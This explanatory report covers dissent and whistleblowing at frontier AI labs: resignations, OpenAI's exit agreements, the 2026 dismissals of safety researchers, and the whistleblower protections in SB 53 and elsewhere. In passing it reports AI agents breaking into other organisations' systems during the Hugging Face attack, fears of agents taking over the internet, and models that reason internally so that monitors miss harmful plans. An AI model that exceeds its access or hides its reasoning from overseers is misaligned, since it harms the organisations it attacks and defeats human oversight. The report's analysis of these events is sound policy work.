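On 12 September, four days after Coxon's thread, Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis quickly expressed support. Mowshowitz calls Coxon's resignation the "tipping point" of a preference cascade, in which people who had hidden an opinion voice it once they see others doing so. That may be a good description of what happened among researchers and the public. Whether the resignation moved the chief executives is a different question, and the order of events is important:

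- **June:** Anthropic urged AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Amodei told Good Morning America that "we should be willing to at least try" a pause, provided that all the relevant players agreed and others could verify it.
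- **July:** OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two weeks later Amodei signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, and Altman said that the industry might have to pace its work.
- **Over the summer:** OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and testing after their models had broken into other organisations' systems.
- **8 September:** OpenAI briefed reporters on its mathematical result, and Coxon posted his thread that evening.
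- **12 September:** Amodei published his essay.

Amodei had supported a coordinated slowdown for three months before Coxon resigned. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for going further: AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its next generation, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. He took his key phrase, "pacing the frontier", from the July statement and linked to it. He did not name Coxon, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out.

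A chief executive has reason not to credit an employee who has just resigned in protest, so Amodei's silence is weak evidence. The plan itself is better evidence, because a company would be unlikely to settle its terms in four days. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's and to letting them publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Coxon's own thread also supports the other explanation, because he wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable.

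The resignation could still have affected when the essay came out and how people received it. By 12 September millions of people were asking why companies were building something that their own researchers feared. Senior Anthropic staff had publicly agreed with Coxon, and because the company depends on them, it had a strong reason to show that it was listening. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which led some readers to dismiss the essay as marketing. Outsiders can't separate these motives without knowing when Amodei began writing and when Anthropic first discussed the plan with evaluators.

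Amodei would most likely have published a similar plan without Coxon, perhaps later and to a smaller audience. Altman, Musk and Hassabis were responding to Amodei's plan, so Coxon influenced them even less directly.

The two men also wanted different things. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", and said that Coxon had been criticising the whole industry, not Anthropic (Mint's *'World has to work together...'*). But Coxon had called both OpenAI and Anthropic irresponsible. Paddo argues that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but rejected his solution, since Amodei ruled out halting model training. The only step Anthropic promised to take alone was admitting the evaluators. It had begun working with them by November, when Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was still "both infeasible and undesirable". President Trump also rejected a slowdown.

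### Who is left behind?

If the most cautious employees leave, those who remain are less cautious on average. This is a selection effect, a change in the average views of a workforce caused by who joins, leaves or is dismissed. It matters because the people who stay write the next letter, run the next safety test and attend the meetings where managers decide on a launch.

The effect of resignations on the share of cautious researchers depends heavily on hiring. In a hypothetical company, 300 of 1,000 researchers would speak up against a risky launch. In one year, 20% of those 300 leave, along with 10% of the others. That leaves 240 cautious researchers out of 870, or about 28%, down from 30%. The company then hires 1,000 people, of whom 15% are cautious, and the share drops to 21%. If nobody had left, it would still have fallen to 22.5%. In a fast-growing company like this one, new recruits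 can change the share far more than leavers do.

Averages can miss the effect of losing particular people, however. A company may have few employees who are willing to object first, or whom executives trust on technical questions. In Granovetter's threshold model, people act once enough others have, so losing one early signer of a letter can keep many others from signing.

Marks wrote that at Anthropic, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This doesn't fit a simple account in which worried employees leave and less worried ones are promoted. It may instead reflect hiring, if early employees joined because of the company's mission and later recruits were less concerned. Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's technical staff more aware of the dangers than their counterparts elsewhere, but says that many people at the company don't share their attitude. Both men were giving impressions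 and didn't measure these differences.

Resignations may leave a company with fewer cautious employees, but those who move to another developer still work in the industry. OpenAI lost a critic when Leike left, but he went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic. Whether such a move helps depends on which company needed the person more. A careful company with many safety researchers can develop methods that others copy, but it may already be the least likely to make a reckless decision. If cautious people gather there, fewer remain to object at companies where the danger is greater.

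The other reply is that people who leave can inform the public. This argument is strongest when they report something outsiders could not have known, as Robinson did when he described whom OpenAI did not hire. It is weaker when they repeat a known opinion, though Coxon's case shows that even this can draw attention at the right time.

### The argument for staying

Employees who stay can see unreleased models and internal test results and raise problems before a launch. They can also still threaten to leave. A former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months.

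The effect of a resignation depends on the employee's job. A safety researcher who resigns stops doing work that might have made a model safer. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so by leaving he ended his small contribution to the race he objected to. The effect could be large if many pretraining researchers left at once.

Staying has its own risks. An employee may keep waiting for a better moment to object while their shares grow in value. A company can also point to its safety staff as evidence that it is careful, whether or not its executives listen to them. Lambert thinks people inside the leading companies, especially Anthropic, hold such intense beliefs about AI that they judge its progress and dangers less well. If he is right, employees who stay for a long time might become worse at predicting the models' effects even as they learn more about the models themselves.

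Coxon asked other researchers whether they would keep quiet because progress seemed inevitable, or use the moment to push for different conditions. He did not tell them to resign. Hubinger and Marks probably had more influence that week than they would have had as former employees, because readers could not dismiss them as people with a grievance. Coxon could accuse the company in terms that few employees would use about their own employer. Coxon and the two employees made each other more persuasive. For that to happen again, employees would have to be able to confirm a former colleague's warning without losing their jobs.

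## How do companies limit dissent by their staff?

About three weeks after Jacob Coxon's thread, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. All three had recently publicly voiced alarm about AI. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, but the researchers call that a pretext.

Companies can also limit dissent more quietly, by requiring departing staff to promise silence, making their shares depend on that promise, keeping plans from people who might object, and hiring people who are unlikely to object. Most of these measures have an ordinary business purpose too. For example, a rule that protects trade secrets may also discourage warnings. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI because former employees and reporters have revealed the most about it, so it doesn't show that OpenAI is stricter than its rivals.

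### Exit agreements and shares

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company. These agreements are common in severance deals, where departing employees get extra money in return. OpenAI instead put employees at risk of losing pay they had already earned.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which entitled them to a share of the company's future profits. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that staff who left would lose even their vested units unless, within 60 days, they signed a release giving up legal claims against OpenAI. The release also contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and barred signatories from revealing that the agreement existed.

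Other terms let OpenAI exclude people from its tender offers, so a former employee who kept units worth $2 million might be unable to sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he had given up equity to remain free to do so. He estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, later said that he had also refused, at a cost of close to $1 million. Nobody has published a count of the people who signed.

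Sam Altman responded within a day or so of Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, which he had signed, that gave OpenAI powers to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without studying every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew.

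OpenAI soon told former employees that they would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from existing non-disparagement promises unless these were mutual. In June, CNBC reported that former staff would be able to sell as much as current staff in tender offers. Whistleblowers also complained about the agreements to the US securities regulator. When five senators questioned OpenAI that summer, it replied that it had voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions for cancelling vested equity, which it said it had never used.

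It is a weak defence that OpenAI never took back anyone's shares, because a company doesn't have to take shares away if the fear of losing them makes people sign. The secrecy clause also kept signatories from warning colleagues who had not yet left. OpenAI dropped the arrangement soon after it became public, probably because it needed to keep recruiting people who would one day be asked to sign.

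### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that the company had investigated first, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever.

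Aschenbrenner gave his own account of his dismissal from OpenAI in a podcast interview, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8* (thezvi). He had written a memo urging the company to protect its algorithmic secrets and model weights from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to the board, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. Before dismissing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety and about the Superalignment team's loyalty.

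The alleged leak was a document that Aschenbrenner had shared with three outside researchers, which he called harmless brainstorming. He says OpenAI told him that his security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not cause his departure. Since Aschenbrenner admits sharing the document, he and OpenAI mainly disagree about how sensitive it was and whether OpenAI would have fired someone else for sharing it.

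### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes as it works through a problem. People who read this text can sometimes catch a model planning something harmful. They would lose that ability if developers built models that did more of their reasoning internally. Jasmine Wang, who became a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, was a co-author.

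In summer 2026 the three raised concerns inside OpenAI about such designs. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes how this brought them into contact with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

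Korbak's contact with Greenblatt came through METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, didn't want METR to see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. He and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

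On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI then opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

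#### The two accounts

The researchers published a four-page letter to board members and OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October. They denied being The Information's source and said they had followed the working norms of the time. They asked OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company, as it had promised, and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. They also asked for clear rules on working with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi).

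OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement, which Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, agreed that models should remain monitorable, and promised contracts with outside assessors. They did not describe the further breach, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

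The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons when it dismissed them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared intellectual property |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

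Both sides agree that Korbak used Signal with Greenblatt and that OpenAI had not approved the app. OpenAI said that Signal was not the sole reason for the dismissals, which confirms that it was one reason. The company also said that it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which leaves unclear what it objected to.

Other claims come from only one side. The researchers say that they passed on nothing confidential and that OpenAI had cleared their contacts, and Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to The Information. OpenAI says that there was a further breach. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It has published no evidence for either statement. METR declined to comment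 on the dismissals.

Korbak calls the disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they do protect people whose phones are stolen or hacked. They also stop an employer from checking what somebody sent, so the deleted messages can neither prove the leak nor clear the person accused of it.

OpenAI dismissed three of its most outspoken safety advocates at once, which looks suspicious. But an honest investigation into leaks to a safety organisation would also have found mostly critics, because employees who worry about safety are the most likely to talk to such organisations. The mismatch between OpenAI's public account and the reasons it reportedly gave in private is stronger evidence against the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way. If so, the company should be able to explain why it later referred to something worse.

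The researchers don't all seem certain that OpenAI meant to punish them. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning about the loss of monitoring. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports Balesni saying that part of him wished the cause was just a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep. Investigators may have treated ordinary contact with outsiders as suspicious because the company was anxious about leaks. That would explain the dismissals without a deliberate plan to silence critics, though they might affect other employees in much the same way as such a plan.

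#### Lawmakers and the new assessors

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said in response to the first report that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed others for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

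*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an earlier warning that the lawmakers also raised, citing The New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

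On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. This met part of the researchers' request and eased their fear that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. California sued OpenAI the same week. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. His accusation is about how OpenAI develops its models, not why it dismissed the three researchers.

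### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to guard their model designs. A rival that learns how a model works can save months of expensive research. A government or criminal group that steals a dangerous model can use it without the developer's safeguards. Weeks before the dismissals became public, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

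A leak can also make AI less safe even if the leaker means well. When The Information published its story about Astra, Pachocki worried that it might start an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. Competitors who learn that a less transparent design performs better have a reason to copy it.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic restricts the sharing of model designs. It tells its employees not to share model architectures with the METR staff it is admitting, because of the high risk of a leak. Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI protected its secrets too little.

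Companies add that employees need to trust one another. Researchers discuss unfinished ideas and embarrassing failures more freely if they don't expect to read about them in the press. A leak can lead managers to invite fewer people to meetings and write less down, which makes internal debate worse.

OpenAI says that debate inside the company is often "spirited and highly critical", and there is some evidence for this. Mowshowitz reprints a post in which Korbak, still an employee, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had publicly put the chance that AI will kill everyone at more than 10%. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" when current and former staff called for better protection.

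These arguments justify rules against disclosing weights and designs. They give less support to secrecy about risks, missed tests or overruled warnings, because an employee could describe most of these without revealing how to build a model. Cases are harder when the secret design is itself the risk, as with models that hide more of their reasoning, because an employee can't warn outsiders about the design without revealing something about it. In those cases, a trusted assessor who is allowed to see the design is more useful than a general right to publish.

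### Keeping plans within small groups

Compartmentalisation means limiting knowledge of a project to the people who need it for their work. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI called its version "information tenting". While the company was developing its first reasoning model, employees had to check that a colleague was in the group allowed to know about the model before discussing it in shared offices.

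Limiting who knows about a project protects secrets, but it also reduces the number of possible objectors. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers would oppose a new model design if they knew about it. If only 30 researchers know, and they are typical of the rest, about nine will object. In Granovetter's threshold model, an employee who joins a protest only after 20 others have joined will never join this one, however strong their views. Managers may also choose people for the project who already like the idea.

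Leaks are also easier to trace when fewer people know a secret. If a secret reaches the press and only 30 people knew it, rather than 1,000, a security team can question all of them within days. Someone in a small group therefore takes a much greater risk by talking to a journalist, even about a real danger.

By early 2024, OpenAI was preparing to investigate its own staff. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* describes a job listing for an "insider risk investigator" whose duties included analysing "anomalous activities".

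Restrictions on publishing keep information from people outside the company. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of advanced AI. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left in October 2024, also described tightening limits on what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). Brundage's complaint is less likely to come from bitterness, since he thanked Altman for comments on a draft of his farewell post.

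OpenAI has also limited what its new assessors can learn from employees. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors from Apollo Research may talk freely only to staff the company has approved in advance. If another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read employees' messages on the internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

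Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz, who lists these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi), welcomed the programme but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours, but an employee who wants to warn an assessor privately may first have to alert the company.

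### Hiring

Hiring can reduce dissent even if nobody intends it to. A fast-growing company soon consists mostly of newcomers. At the average growth rate of Anthropic's research and engineering staff, a group of 100 becomes 252 in twelve months, and at least 60% of the larger group will have joined during that year. Most of a newcomer's shares usually haven't vested yet. Newcomers also haven't seen which objections managers tolerate or which colleagues will back them up.

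OpenAI has lost some experienced critics. Of ten research and policy staff whom OpenAI credited on a Superalignment grants programme in December 2023, only three remained by mid-May 2024, according to Transformer. Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe had also left, and none of them appears to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. Three of the four left by choice and may have withheld their signatures for the same reasons that later led them to leave, so this doesn't show that OpenAI punished people for not signing.

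There is little public evidence that any frontier developer rejects applicants for their views on safety. OpenAI hired Korbak and Balesni after they had published on monitoring, so it must have known they cared about it. The dismissals may do more than any screening to change who applies. A safety researcher with several offers could reasonably avoid a company where talking to auditors seems risky, and OpenAI would then have fewer applicants who are likely to object.

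### The chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when fear of the consequences stops people from saying something they would otherwise have said. It is hard to observe because a company whose staff withhold warnings looks much like one whose staff have nothing to warn about.

A dismissal can have this effect even if the company changes none of its rules. Suppose an engineer with $5 million in unvested shares thinks speaking frankly to an outside assessor carries a 1% chance of dismissal. The expected loss is $50,000. If the news from OpenAI raises the engineer's estimate to 4%, the expected loss rises to $200,000, and a minor concern may no longer seem worth mentioning. The engineer would make this estimate without knowing exactly what the three researchers did.

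That uncertainty can make the effect worse. If OpenAI had said it dismissed people for revealing a particular design, others could avoid that subject and speak about everything else. Without an explanation, a cautious employee may avoid outside safety groups altogether. But giving details can also hurt a company. Mowshowitz thinks the specific reason Aschenbrenner says he received made OpenAI look worse, so the company may have learned to say less.

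The direct evidence that the dismissals at OpenAI discouraged other staff from speaking up is secondhand. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns and to talk to third parties, and Wang feared that employees would not tell auditors what was really going on. Both have an interest in showing that their dismissals did harm, though they also know people inside the company. Mowshowitz noticed that current staff, who often post about the company, had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, following legal advice, or respecting their colleagues' privacy.

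At least some employees can still criticize their company publicly. After David Robinson resigned in October, Joshua Achiam publicly agreed with the core of his criticism while still working at OpenAI. But Achiam is well known, and a junior researcher may not feel as safe.

The exit agreements show more clearly how such an effect works, because people could say what they had held back once OpenAI withdrew the agreements. Within two weeks, former employees signed the Right to Warn letter of June 2024 by name. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, so withdrawing the agreements had evidently not removed the fear of losing a job.

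OpenAI could measure better than any outsider whether its staff have become less willing to raise concerns. It could compare the number of concerns staff raised through managers and the hotline before and after October 2026, and ask employees in an anonymous survey whether they had withheld any. A fall in reports would be hard to interpret on its own, because the company also changed its monitoring and paused some of its most dangerous work that autumn. The survey would help show whether staff had seen fewer problems or had become less willing to report them. The outside assessors could run the survey, but under Apollo's current terms they might need OpenAI's confirmation before publishing what employees told them.

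## What do whistleblower laws and reporting channels protect?

An employee who warns someone about a dangerous AI model is often legally protected from dismissal only if the company has broken a law. The United States has no single whistleblower statute. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of danger as well as crime, but only for government employees. Laws protecting private-sector workers mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

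This matters in AI because much of what worries safety researchers is legal. An engineer who tells a regulator about false accounts is in a safer position than one who warns that the company is about to release a model it may not be able to control.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers described this gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They also complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. Seven signed by name, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked for a frontier developer.

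The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with pay that people have already earned.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets.
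4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the last principle, employees should be free to go straight to the public until their company has an adequate anonymous process. Once it does, the signatories accept that employees should use that process first.

These were requests to companies, so a company that adopted all four could later drop them, as Google dropped its pledge on weapons. Making them rights would require a contract or a law.

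### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

Also in June 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. They followed up on 1 July with a letter to its chair, Gary Gensler. They chose the SEC because it already had rules on non-disclosure agreements. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, these rules prohibit agreements that discourage employees or investors from raising concerns with regulators.

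The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They said the agreements also made staff give up any government reward for whistleblowing, as Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* reported. The SEC pays some people who report securities fraud, so this term would have removed a reason to come forward. The consent requirement is worse, because employees would have to tell the company about a report before making it. It was unclear at the time whether the agreements were still in effect.

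These terms went beyond the exit agreements OpenAI had withdrawn that spring, which mainly concerned criticism of the company. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Sam Altman with concerns that the agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024).

The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. A fully successful complaint could have stopped OpenAI from blocking reports to regulators, but an employee who reported a danger that broke no law might still have had no protection against dismissal.

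### California's law and the federal bill

Two measures deal directly with AI staff. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is still a bill.

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors of any business |
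| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk; a breach of the state's frontier AI act | A breach of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues with authority to act |
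| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees, on top of remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover a narrow group of people. A safety researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not have. An older California law still protects other employees who report legal violations, including violations of SB 53.

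The definition of catastrophic risk is also demanding. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
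- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

An employee can report before anyone has died, because the threshold applies to the harm they fear. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out many serious worries. A chatbot that drives vulnerable users to suicide one at a time would not qualify, because no single incident harms more than 50 people. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. This matters for the staff who objected to military contracts at Google and OpenAI, because a warning about lawful military use would not count.

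Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only above this threshold, which is accurate for reports about danger but not for the other kind of report in the table. The act also requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If one of these companies skips tests it promised to run, a covered employee can report the breach without predicting any deaths. SB 53 therefore gives some legal force to safety promises that companies were previously free to ignore.

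#### Anonymous reports inside the company

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns to the company anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except with any officer or director accused in the report.

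This meets part of the Right to Warn letter's second principle, but the channel reaches only the company itself, and the signatories wanted one that also reached regulators and independent experts. Monthly updates should make it harder for managers to bury a report, and sharing reports with directors each quarter should keep them from easily claiming ignorance. OpenAI's directors would have had some use for such a channel in November 2023, when they complained in part that they could not trust what Altman told them.

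Anonymity is hard to guarantee because a detailed report from someone on a small project team may identify its author even without a name. The employee would have to either leave out details that make the report credible or risk being identified.

SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish their internal procedures. Outsiders should learn a little more from the annual reports that the attorney general must publish starting in 2027. These will contain anonymised information about disclosures the attorney general's office has reviewed, but not about concerns that stayed inside the company.

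#### Proving retaliation

A company rarely admits that it dismissed someone for raising a concern. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and in an ordinary lawsuit the employee would struggle to prove the company's motive.

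SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons, which would be hard with a vague explanation. But the employee must still have made a protected report, and an objection about child safety in a consumer product would seldom meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

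A court can also issue a temporary order before it decides the case, if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The court must consider the chilling effect on other employees, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

The federal bill's remedies are larger but would probably take longer to obtain. A dismissed employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An engineer with a salary of $400,000 and $5 million in unvested shares who won after two years would receive $1.6 million in double back pay if the court counted only salary. The bill does not mention shares, so to recover the $5 million the engineer would depend on reinstatement or on the court's power to award "any other appropriate remedy".

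Grassley's bill would also void any contract that waives these rights, including agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. Unlike the SEC's programme, it offers no reward for reporting (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026).

#### What has happened to the federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its health, education and labour committee. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

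In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress considers essential to pass. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. That bill was still pending on 5 November.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the whistleblower bill has not passed when the new Congress begins in January, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. That would delay the bill more than defeat it, since half of its original sponsors are Democrats. At the start of December, the defence bill was the only remaining chance to pass it in 2026.

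### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Most states protect only reports of legal violations, but Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the exception. Its general whistleblower law, Section 740 of the Labor Law, also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law applies to employees in every industry, so a pretraining engineer would have the same protection as a safety researcher. Employees can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they usually have to try to alert the employer before going to a public body.

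New York and Illinois also have newer laws on frontier AI safety. Even where these laws include no whistleblower protections, they matter to whistleblowers because each new duty on developers adds a kind of violation that employees can report under general law.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive also protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. They can report inside the company or to a public authority. They can also go to the press if earlier reports brought no proper response, or if they have good reason to believe there is an imminent danger. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill has an equivalent rule.

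### A model whose reasoning nobody can read

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco learns that their company's new model does most of its reasoning internally, in a form people can't read. The researcher thinks monitors would no longer notice if the model planned something harmful. The company has broken no rules and kept every published promise. Whether the researcher can safely report this concern depends heavily on whom they tell.

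If the researcher told a manager about the design, SB 53 would protect them only if they had reasonable cause to believe that it created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. For the design to lead to a catastrophe, the model has to form a harmful plan, the monitors have to miss it, and the resulting disaster has to be of the required size. If the researcher put the chances of these steps at 10%, 50% and 5%, the overall chance would be 0.25%, or one in 400. Many people would find that alarming for a disaster that could kill more than 50 people. But SB 53 doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material", so the researcher can't know whether a court would find this one large enough.

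The federal bill would be easier to satisfy because it has no threshold of deaths or damage. But the danger must be "specific", which is hard to show when the researcher can explain how monitoring fails but not what the model would do or when. The bill also refers to a company's *failure to respond* to a danger, so it may not cover the first warning, when managers have only just heard of the problem. A sensible researcher would describe the danger in writing and ask what the company intended to do, so that a poor answer or silence could support a later report.

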